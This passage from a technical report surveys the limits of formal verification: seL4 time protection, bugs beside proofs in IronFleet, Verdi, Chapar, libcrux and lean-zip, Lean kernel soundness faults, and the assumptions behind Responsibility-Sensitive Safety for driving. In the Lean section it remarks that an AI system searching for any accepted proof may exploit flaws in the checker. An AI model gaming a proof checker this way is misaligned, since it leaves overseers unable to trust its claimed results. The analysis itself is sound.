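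Existing processors do not fully allow this. Tests in 2019 on x86 and Arm processors found no instruction to reset many of their internal buffers, and no way to switch some of these off. Researchers at ETH Zurich have since added an instruction called `fence.t` to a RISC-V processor, which resets all state inside the core and waits for a set time.

The waiting time also has to be right. The developers once verified upper bounds on the kernel's execution time on an ARM11 processor (Trustworthy Systems, *The seL4 verification project*). seL4 13.0.0 dropped support for the ARM1136, a processor in that family. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues are redoing the analysis (*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, 2026), and in July 2026 they were still working on reliable timings for individual instructions.

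Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* reports that work on the proof of time protection stopped when an Australian grant ran out, and restarted after the German Cyberagentur, a government research agency, announced new funding in January 2025. The researchers must show that when the kernel works for one domain, it touches only memory addresses assigned to that domain. Otherwise the kernel's reads could disturb another domain's part of the cache.

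The team first planned to have the abstract specification record every address the kernel touched. Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026) that the record changed at more than 125 points, while many existing proofs depended on steps that changed nothing. More than 685 proofs were still broken after the team had repaired others. The C code also touches addresses that do not exist in the abstract specification, so proving that the specification stays within bounds does not prove that the code does. The chain of proofs that extends integrity down to machine code does not automatically extend a property about addresses.

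Under the new plan, each domain has a set of addresses fixed in advance, and the proof must show that the kernel's references to objects never point outside that set. In September 2026 the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress. The next step is to extend it to the C code, and Liang (2025) has demonstrated a method for this on a small part of the kernel. The finished theorem will depend on the hardware resetting its state as specified, so a partner company, PlanV, is to verify the implementation of `fence.t`.

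## Bugs found around proofs in distributed, cryptographic and compression software

seL4's defect record comes mainly from the project that maintains it. Outsiders have searched other proved software for faults: three distributed systems, two cryptographic libraries and a compression program. Most of the faults they found were next to the proofs, but in the cryptographic case the two sides disagree about what the proofs covered.

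### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system stores copies of its data on several servers so it can keep working when one crashes. The servers must agree on the order of client requests even though the network can lose, delay or repeat messages. Protocols for reaching this agreement, such as Paxos and Raft, are difficult to implement.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet implements a form of Paxos and Verdi implements Raft. Chapar is a data store designed to provide causal consistency, meaning that a client who sees the effect of an event can also see its cause. The group reviewed the code and specifications, and looked in each system for the kinds of bug they had found in the others. They also ran the servers under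 a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program disturbed or malformed input.

The study found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Three were in verification tools and two in specifications. None were in the protocols, although the search lasted more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs.

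One of the shim-layer bugs broke Chapar's central guarantee. Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat messages, but the algorithm Chapar implements assumes a reliable network. In the group's test, client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers A's first update again. The receiving server confirms that every update this one depends on has already arrived and applies it a second time, so "NA" overwrites "Request". Client C then reads "Reply" under the second key but "NA" under the first.

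Chapar's developers answered that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model describes. That is correct, and it means the bug came from a false assumption about UDP. But it came equally from the unproved shim layer, which could have discarded repeated messages and did not.

Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar showed that servers never give a wrong answer, but the developers did not try to prove that servers keep answering. One of the crashes happened in a function that Coq had generated from proved code. When a Verdi server falls behind, the leader lists the entries that server missed, using a function that calls itself once per entry and takes up stack memory with each call. After more than 500,000 missed requests, the stack ran out and the leader crashed. The recovering server could then have crashed every other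 leader in turn. The function was proved to build the correct list, but the proof did not model the memory it needed.

A bug in IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, let programs pass without any proof. NuBuild runs the verifier Dafny on each file and reads its output. Dafny prints a summary with the number of errors, then another line if its solver has crashed. The summary did not count a crash as an error, and NuBuild read no further, so it reported success and built the program, even if the program asserted that false was true. This happened in practice because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, which kept the solver from starting. The group's patch made NuBuild look for the crash message first.

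IronFleet's specification also failed to require servers to recognise repeated requests. A client that receives no reply sends its request again, and a server that does not recognise the repeat will increase a counter twice instead of once. IronFleet's code did recognise repeats. The group switched this feature off by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. They also proved, from the specifications of IronFleet and its example counter, that a single request could leave the counter in any state.

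IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification did not guarantee that each request would be handled exactly once, but they did not consider this a bug. They had known about it, and they held that linearizability, the property they had proved, does not include that guarantee. Linearizability means, roughly, that the servers appear to clients as a single server handling one request at a time. The developers said the application could remove repeated requests itself, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. No user was harmed, because the code provided the guarantee even though the specification did not require it. But a later edit could have removed this feature without causing the proof to fail.

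The other specification bug was in one of Chapar's example clients, a photo-sharing program. In a branch that runs only when a post reads "Uploaded", the program checked that the post was not empty, which was always true there. It should have checked the photo.

The group built a testing tool, PK, that finds 13 of the 16 bugs. It repeats and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes halfway, produces spurious system errors, and gives the verifier programs it should reject. To test a specification, it disables pieces of the code at random and checks whether the proof still succeeds. On three IronFleet functions, it needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to produce a version that passed verification but no longer recognised repeated requests. PK misses Chapar's faulty check, the stack overflow, and a bug that made Dafny report success when the user interrupted it. The group designed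 PK after studying these 16 bugs, so the score is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs it would find.

To see what proof might prevent, they also sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four unproved systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). Most were in parts that the prototypes barely have, such as management tools and local storage. Only 58 were in communication, recovery, logging or the protocol, and 12 of those were protocol bugs. If protocol bugs had the same share in the proved systems, a set of 11 bugs in running servers would include none only about 8 percent of the time. Their absence is therefore moderate evidence that the proofs worked, and it is stronger because the group was searching for protocol bugs in particular. Protocol bugs were only 2 percent of all 555, and at that share 11 bugs would include none about 79 percent of the time, so their absence would mean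 little.

### The dispute over libcrux and hpke-rs

Cryspen, which sells high-assurance software and services, maintains two cryptographic libraries written in Rust. hpke-rs implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to a recipient's public key. libcrux includes ML-KEM, for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, both designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*, a language for writing and checking proofs.

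In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities in these libraries that he says escaped formal verification. He placed nine in unproved code and four in "formally verified specification and proof code". He also has a commercial interest, since his firm, Symbolic Software, sells cryptographic audits and in May 2026 released hpke-ng, a rival to hpke-rs that it advertises as faster (Symbolic Software, 2026). Some of his publications call Cryspen "CE Labs".

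Two of the nine faults in unproved code were safety checks that could never trigger. HPKE uses a message counter to compute a number for each message, called a nonce, which must not repeat under the same key. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), hpke-rs stored the counter in 32 bits and compared it with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter in production builds would return to zero and nonces would repeat. An eavesdropper could then combine two messages with the same nonce and learn how their contents differ. Sending that many messages would take about 50 days at 1,000 a second, so the fault probably affected few users, and ordinary testing was unlikely to expose it.

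The other check was in ML-DSA. A signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject it if any of them is too large. At the lowest security level, the standard requires each number to have an absolute value below 130,994. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) explains that libcrux used the right limit when signing, but its verifier doubled one constant and so compared the numbers with 262,066. The signature format cannot hold anything above 131,072, so this check never rejected a signature. A malicious signer could therefore produce a signature that libcrux accepts and other software rejects. This would be dangerous where different programs must agree on whether a signature is valid, but it does not by itself let someone without the secret key forge one.

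Cryspen did not dispute that these were bugs. It corrected the signature check in March 2026. Its advisory for hpke-rs, reproduced by GCVE, credits Kobeissi with first reporting the counter problem. Lutra Security's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-76234* (2026) lists further bugs fixed in libcrux, including one that crashed the program instead of returning an error.

The four faults that Kobeissi places inside the verified part are harder to classify. One was in the specification of ML-KEM, which shrinks numbers by rounding them and later expands them again. To expand a number x that has d bits, one multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. With whole-number arithmetic, this means adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down:

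decompress(x) = ⌊(3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, Cryspen's specification always added 1,664, which is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. For decompression with d = 1 and x = 0, the specification therefore gave 1664/2 = 832 instead of 0.

The Rust code used the correct formula, so an attempt to complete the proof that it matched this specification should have failed and exposed the specification's mistake. Symbolic Software found that Cryspen's build settings "admitted" the relevant module, which means F* accepted its claims without checking them. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

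Another fault was in the ML-DSA proofs, which need a description of how Intel processors multiply. The F* function for multiplying two numbers x and y multiplied x by x instead. An annotation hid the function's body from the solver, which relied instead on statements that F* accepted without proof, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero.

Symbolic Software's conclusion that the solver would accept incorrect code as correct does not seem to follow from its own description. The statements that the solver used describe ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor does, so a proof that used only them would reach the right conclusions. A proof that also used the function's body could prove false claims. For x = 3 and y = 0, the body gives 9 and the statements give 0, and any claim can be proved from 9 = 0.

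In one of the remaining two cases, the specification of ML-KEM encryption left out a conversion between two representations of the same data. In the other, a lemma gave a one-bit bound for the output of a function that returns 12-bit numbers. By Symbolic Software's own account, the running code was correct in all four cases, and the fault was in the evidence offered for it. Whether these were "bugs in verified code" depends on the meaning of "verified". Cryspen's documentation supports Kobeissi's label for the ML-KEM faults, but if nobody checked the proofs, as he says, that code had not been verified.

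Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had replied to the first reports on 12 February 2026. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), he wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". This was before Kobeissi made his claims about the verified part, so it does not answer them. Bhargavan described libcrux as young, only partly verified and still in pre-release. He also took responsibility for an earlier bug, which Filippo Valsorda had reported in November 2025. libcrux had generated different ML-DSA keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of Arm machine, because unproved code standing in for a processor instruction was wrong. Bhargavan's test machines had never run that code.

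Bhargavan wrote that any change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen merges it, which seems to conflict with Kobeissi's findings. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated check that enables the proofs of the modules marked as slow, including the module with the false lemma. Both could be true if Bhargavan's "verification" leaves out admitted modules. The logs of the automated checks would settle this.

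Bhargavan gave a longer history for HACL*, an older library that he helped create and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of F* code with proofs, and a tool generates 135,000 lines of C from it. Another 1,800 lines of connecting C code are unproved. Between 2017 and 2026 the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, for instance on platforms the developers had not tested.

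The two specification errors were worse than the wrong constant in ML-KEM. The HACL* developers had to change the code as well as the proofs, which suggests that the proved code had followed a wrong specification. Bhargavan also wrote that large verified components had "remained bug-free", which is consistent with these errors only if they are counted as bugs in the specification rather than the code, as they are in seL4's record.

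By April 2026, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had raised Kobeissi's count to sixteen vulnerabilities in six Cryspen projects. To examine the translation from Rust to F*, Kobeissi also wrote five programs that compile, pass functional tests and translate without a warning, although each has a security gap. In some of them, the F* version behaves differently from the Rust program, so a proof about the translation would not apply to the program. Because he built these examples on purpose, they are evidence of what hax can miss, but not that libcrux contains such faults.

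### lean-zip: a hundred million runs

In early 2026 an AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and then proved the new program, lean-zip, correct. Leonardo de Moura (2026) summed up the result in his talk slides, *Lean*, as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." He told The Peterman Post that his colleague Kim Morrison had started the project with a prompt.

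One of the main theorems says that, for any data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

lean-zip's proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original rules out losing data by compressing it. The same property would hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. It also doesn't cover files that the compressor did not produce, which are the kind an attacker would send. lean-zip has other proofs about parts of the compression method, but none for the code that opens ZIP archives.

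Kiran Gopinathan tested the program in April 2026 and described the result in the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!). Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the testing would not learn that the code was proved and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers with tools that detect memory errors, for a total of 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

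The agent found no memory errors in the proved code. The theorem is not the only explanation, because Lean manages memory automatically, which prevents most such errors even in unproved code. The tools checked for memory errors and undefined behaviour, not wrong output, so the runs mostly tested something other than the theorem.

The experiment uncovered a heap buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for it, in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file whose header falsely gives this size triggers the error. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan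 published.

The code that opens archives had a related fault. It passed the size given in the header to the runtime without comparing it with the real size of the file, so a small file whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program by exhausting its memory. The ordinary `unzip` program makes this comparison first. The runtime belongs to the trusted computing base, whereas the archive code was an unproved part of lean-zip, but an attacker could reach both through the same field of the same file.

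### When the checker accepts a false proof

The Lean runtime's fault could crash or corrupt a running program, but a fault in proof checking can make a false theorem look true. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two faults that let someone prove any statement, even a false one. Both were in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs.

The Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July describe a fault that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already subvert proof checking in simpler ways, so the developers recommend checking untrusted proofs with a separate tool, comparator, which this fault did not affect.

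The fault repaired six days later was more serious. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, on 25 July. The proof had no unfinished steps, and the kernel accepted it because of an error in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Three days later Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", and the developers issued a repair within an hour. According to the Lean (2026) release notes of 28 July, the fault also let false proofs past comparator. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this fault. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit it and an unrelated fault in nanoda at the same time, so agreement between two checkers is weaker evidence that a proof is valid if the proof was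 designed to exploit faults in both.

Monniaux and Boulmé worry little about errors in Coq because CompCert's developers would hit one only by accident. That reason is weaker when an AI system searches for any proof that the checker will accept, because the easiest one to find may rely on a flaw in the checker.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a different flaw, outside the kernel. Lean's `native_decide` command can prove some statements by running compiled code and accepting its answer. For one function that extracts part of a string, the compiled code disagreed with the definition used in proofs. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the whole original string. The testers combined the two answers into a contradiction and used it to "prove"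 Fermat's Last Theorem.

The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed the related memory problem in about three hours and the disagreement itself in five days. A careful reader could have caught the false proof with Lean's `#print axioms` command, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For the false proof, it listed an extra axiom that `native_decide` had added. An assessor can use the command to check whether a proof relies on compiled code, but it would not have exposed the kernel faults, because a kernel error is not an axiom.

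### Why the counts are not failure rates

The counts below come from people who used different methods and different definitions.

| Software and source | Proved code that runs | Unproved code | Specifications and proofs | Proof tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (Fonseca and colleagues) | 0 in the protocols | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 0 | 9 | 4 | not counted |
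| HACL* (Bhargavan) | 0 by his definition | several, no number given | 2 | none mentioned |
| lean-zip (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) | 0 memory errors | 1 | none reported | 1 |

None of these bug counts gives a failure rate, because none comes with a measure of exposure, such as hours of use or number of requests. The three prototypes Fonseca studied had few users, whereas HACL* has run in Firefox and Linux. Search effort was also uneven, as with CompCert. Gopinathan's agent ran on lean-zip for one weekend, and Kobeissi looked where he expected to find weaknesses in a competitor's product.

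The counts in each column also depend on who classifies the bugs. Verdi's stack overflow is among the eleven shim-layer bugs, although the function that crashed came from proved code. IronFleet's developers would remove one of the two specification bugs. If Kobeissi's four faults count as unfinished work, his second row has 13 bugs in unproved code and none in finished proofs.

For lean-zip the number of runs is known, and the calculation used for CompCert's clean runs would give fewer than about 3 failures in 100 million. But that calculation requires a random sample of the files that lean-zip will meet, whereas a fuzzer keeps changing earlier inputs to reach new parts of a program. The overflow in Lean's runtime shows that an attacker can easily trigger a fault that random inputs would almost never reach. Only the 24 largest of the 2^64 sizes that the header can claim make the sum wrap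 around, so a size chosen at random would do so about once in 800 million billion attempts, while an attacker who knows about the fault needs only one attempt.

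## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a proof of safe driving distances and its assumptions

Proofs about compilers, kernels and libraries rest mainly on assumptions about machines. A proof about driving also needs assumptions about people, because another driver can hit a car that has done nothing wrong. In 2017, three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that makes these assumptions explicit.

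Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted a proof because testing would take too long. They put the death rate of human driving at about one per million hours and argued that people would accept self-driving cars only if they were a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the car's planning software would mean repeating the test.

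### The rules and the theorem

RSS starts from five informal rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The rules are an interpretation of the legal "duty of care", which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

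Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes its rules precise by defining a safe distance along the road and another across it. A situation becomes dangerous when two cars are too close in both directions at once. Each car must then make its *proper response*. If one car is behind the other, the rear car may do anything during its response time except accelerate beyond a set limit. After that, it must brake at no less than a set rate until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than a set maximum. Cars that drift towards each other sideways must stop drifting. If the other driver fails to respond, a car must also take evasive action, as long as this doesn't break its duties to anyone else.

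The proof is an induction over time. Two cars cannot collide unless the situation between them has first become dangerous, and whenever it does, the proper responses keep them apart until the danger is over. A car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. The definitions are chosen so that these limits never conflict. For example, the basic rules don't oblige a car to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind, because it might have to brake for the car ahead at the same time.

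In a single lane, a car that follows the rules never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than the assumed maximum. On roads in general, the theorem rules out collisions only if everyone follows the rules. The claim that a car following the rules never causes a collision is true by definition, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a road user responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response. The theorem adds that when nothing blocks anyone's view, at least one party to every collision is responsible in this sense.

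The proofs were also less formal than those of CompCert or seL4. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, noted that researchers had written them by hand, without machine checking, and that human error was easy to imagine in complicated scenarios. Each rule also needs a proof for its own driving scenario, and the number of scenarios is huge.

### The following distance

The safe distance between two cars in a lane comes from the worst case the rules allow. When the front car starts to brake, it is moving at speed v_f and the rear car at speed v_r. The front car brakes at the greatest deceleration allowed, b_max. The rear car accelerates at the greatest rate allowed, a, during its response time ρ, then brakes at the least deceleration allowed, b_min.

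During the response time the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches the speed v_r + ρ·a. A car that slows from speed v at a constant rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The rear car therefore needs a further (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min), while the front car moves on by v_f²/(2·b_max). The gap has to cover the difference:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative.

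The formula compares only where the cars stop, so the proof must also show that they don't touch earlier. If b_min is smaller than b_max, then after the cars reach equal speeds, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 metres before it brakes, reaches 31.5 m/s and needs another 124 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres. The safe distance is

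15 + 0.375 + 124.03 − 56.25 ≈ 83 metres

If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 82.7 metres and the safe distance to about 42 metres. The theorem holds for either braking rate. If every car in a lane were 5 metres long and kept exactly its safe distance, the lane would carry about 1,200 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,300 with the shorter one, so a manufacturer has a strong reason to prefer the higher b_min.

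If that choice is too optimistic, the car can crash at high speed. For example, a car might leave 42 metres because its designers expected it to brake at 6 m/s², but manage only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it would hit the stopped car in front at about 18 m/s (65 km/h).

The other numbers matter too. The table changes one value at a time and leaves the rest as in the example.

| Changed value | Safe distance at 30 m/s |
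|---|---|
| none | 83 m |
| rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 42 m |
| rear car brakes at 3 m/s² | 125 m |
| front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| response time of 1 second | 111 m |
| front car stops instantly | 139 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very large b_max makes the assumption almost always true, but also makes a car treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They argued that regulators should set the values, with different values for wet or icy roads and for robotic and human drivers.

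### Testing the assumptions

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how the formula applies on real roads. They confirmed it for common situations, then listed many ways its inputs could be wrong. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye and paid for the research.

A car cannot measure how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. Most cars are not built to brake harder than 1 g, about 9.8 m/s², but owners can fit better brakes or tyres, and hitting a boulder can stop a car faster than any brake. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car, 83 metres behind, could hit it at about 34 km/h.

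The rear car's braking is also uncertain, since its brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. The road limits braking too, because the tyres can supply a force no greater than the friction coefficient times the force that presses the car onto the road. With a coefficient of 0.41, a car can brake at about 4 m/s² on a flat road, but gravity reduces this to about 3 m/s² on a 10 percent downhill slope. The safe distance is then 125 metres if the front car can still brake at 8 m/s². It may well be able to, because the two cars' tyres don't touch exactly the same strip of road. The group describes a front car braking on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice. In a bend, the tyres also use part of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking.

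The response time has to cover noticing that the car ahead is braking, deciding what to do and building up pressure in the brakes. In the example, each extra tenth of a second adds about 5.5 metres to the safe distance.

The formula also assumes that the measured speeds and distances are correct. If the car ahead is doing 28 m/s and the sensors report 30, the car keeps a distance about 7 metres too short. If the sensors miss a vehicle altogether, the car does not respond to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving is enough evidence that independent sensing systems that check each other can reach the target of one death per billion hours.

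That saving depends heavily on the systems' mistakes being independent. If two systems each make a dangerous mistake once in about 32,000 hours, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But if 1 percent of one system's mistakes coincide with the other's, perhaps because low sun blinds both, joint failures are about 300 times as frequent.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula itself can miss a collision that happens while both vehicles are still braking, if the rear one has the better brakes. Suppose an engineer wants to shorten the following distance behind a lorry that can brake at no more than 5 m/s², and sets b_max to 5. The engineer's car brakes at 8 m/s², and both vehicles travel at 30 m/s with the other values as before. The formula gives a negative number, so the safe distance is zero. But during the response time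 the car speeds up while the lorry slows down, and the distance between them shrinks by 1 metre. The car is then 4 m/s faster than the lorry, and it closes another 2.7 metres before their speeds are equal. If they start less than 3.7 metres apart, they collide, even though their separate stopping distances would leave the car behind the lorry.

The original proof uses the condition that b_min is smaller than b_max, but the statement of the result omits it. Hasuo later made the condition explicit and called it crucial. A proof assistant would not have accepted the result without it. Koopman's group found the gap by modelling braking manoeuvres and published an extended formula that covers cases where the condition does not hold.

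In their table, the safe distance for two cars at 25 m/s ranges from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with very poor ones, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. No one would accept a car that always kept the longest distance, so they proposed dividing the road conditions into small regions, such as "flat and dry" or "steep and icy", and proving safety separately for each. The car would estimate which region it was in from weather data, maps and its own recent observations.

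This moves the uncertainty from the formula to the choice of region. If the car wrongly chooses a dry-road region, it may leave 40 metres where the table calls for 338. The proposal gives engineers a probability they can try to measure and a physical test they can run for each region. But it can't make the probability of a wrong choice zero, and the car's safety depends on that probability as much as on the proofs.

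Some of the group's examples fall outside any sensible region, such as a car ahead sliding backwards down an icy hill or a lorry spilling slime eels across the road.

### Not to blame, but still in a collision

A car can follow every RSS rule and still be in a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves describe two such cases. In one, a pedestrian waits at a crossing on red while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, "without worrying about the pedestrian". If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

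Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. At 30 km/h, it stops in less than 9 metres. The car complies with RSS at both speeds, but it avoids the collision only at the lower one. A driver who sees a child chasing a ball would slow down, and Koopman's group wanted cars to do the same by switching to a more cautious region when children are nearby.

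In the second case, a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle that the follower could not see. If the follower can't swerve, it hits the stationary vehicle. The follower made no improper response, because the rules let it assume that the leader would keep a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The leader behaved improperly but was not in the collision. The paper concludes that the accident may have no clear responsible party.

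They accepted this because the alternative seemed too cautious. A car travelling at 30 m/s that always allowed for a hidden stationary vehicle would need a gap of about 45 metres, even if it could brake at 10 m/s², and highway drivers commonly keep much less. But with the weaker braking in the earlier example, the ordinary following rule already requires 83 metres.

Critics suspected that RSS was meant to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, called this a misunderstanding. He wrote that human judgment includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame", and that RSS reflects this by requiring a car to avoid a crash even when it has the right of way, and to break traffic law if necessary. He argued that a critic would have to find an accident where RSS assigns blame differently from common sense. Mobileye had found none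 in the US government's catalogue of 37 crash scenarios, which covers 99.4 percent of about 6 million crashes.

Shashua's test checks whether the rules match human judgments about fault, but it can't show how many collisions the rules leave possible. The case of the pedestrian at the red light passes because most people would not blame the driver, even though the pedestrian is hit. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* extends the same analysis, but fitting a scenario into the model does not measure how often a car that obeys the model would crash in it.

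Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, argues that the difference matters for judging cars already on the road. He imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder or more unexpectedly than people do, so human drivers often run into it from behind. If it crashed twice as often as human drivers, its passengers would be twice as likely to be hurt, even if every crash were someone else's fault. The essay doesn't mention RSS, but the example fits it, because the basic rule lets the front car brake at any rate up to b_max, even for an obstacle that isn't there. The rule about evasive action could require more of the front car once it detects someone following too closely, but only if a safe manoeuvre exists.

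He also doubts that companies can judge their own blame fairly. One company reported that its robotaxi had hit a towed vehicle because the tow truck was carrying it improperly. Another of its robotaxis hit the same vehicle during the same tow, and the company later issued a recall to fix the fault.

Reducing blameworthy driving is still a sensible aim, because the theorem would rule out collisions between cars if they all followed the rules. *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye's follow-up, extends the rules to driver-assistance systems on this basis and argues that accidents caused by driving decisions would become rare if everyone complied. But Koopman estimates that robotaxis will share the road with human drivers for at least another decade. He recommends counting all crashes per mile and keeping blame as a second, separate measure.

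### What IEEE 2846 requires

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proposal had called for public agreement on which assumptions are reasonable. IEEE, an engineering association, addressed part of this in its standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. In IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the working group asked whether a model should allow for people jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or only for what experience makes "reasonably foreseeable". The standard takes the second approach.

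IEEE 2846 lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must consider in a set of driving scenarios. It also describes ways to check whether a model considers them. It doesn't endorse RSS or any other model. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the standard lists what must be in W, the knowledge about the world. An assessor can compare a developer's written assumptions with this list.

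A developer could still include an assumption but give it a bad value. IEEE 3321-2024, a companion guide, covers how to find and validate values or ranges for a given situation. According to the IEEE working group's web page (*WG*), errors in perception and prediction are outside the scope of IEEE 2846, and the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios". An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and types of road user.

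### Measured traffic and recent uses

How often real drivers break the following-distance rule depends on its parameters. Hasuo quotes values from a 2020 calibration against recorded driving: a response time of 0.3 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². These give a safe distance of about 70 metres at 30 m/s, so a driver who keeps 60 metres at that speed breaks the rule, but would obey it if b_min were 6 m/s². If highway drivers commonly keep much less than 45 metres, as the RSS authors say, ordinary traffic routinely breaks the rule at the calibrated values.

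Much of the work with road data has therefore gone into fitting the parameters. Elli (2021), in *AV Safety Metrics*, presented one measure of when an automated car is closer than the minimum safe distance and another of whether it makes the proper response. The Institute of Automated Mobility's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* project in Arizona set out to choose values for such measures from recordings of ordinary US driving. If researchers choose values that most drivers satisfy, the violation rate will be low because of that choice, which makes it poor evidence of safety. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) reduces this risk by fitting the model to both safe driving and near-crashes from Los Angeles.

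*Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* (Ahn and Kim) summarises the earlier simulation studies, most of which found that RSS kept cars safe but slowed traffic by requiring longer distances than necessary. The simulations presumably respected the model's assumptions, so they are better evidence of how much the rules slow traffic than of how often the assumptions fail.

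Engineers have also used RSS to supervise a driving system that nobody can verify. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an arrangement in which a complex controller drives while a simple monitor checks the RSS distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the monitor hands control to a second controller that makes the proper response, and it hands control back once the distance is comfortably safe again. The proof needs to cover only the monitor and the second controller. The complex controller drives without this protection in scenarios for which nobody has yet proved a rule, and sensor errors can make the monitor's check wrong in any scenario.

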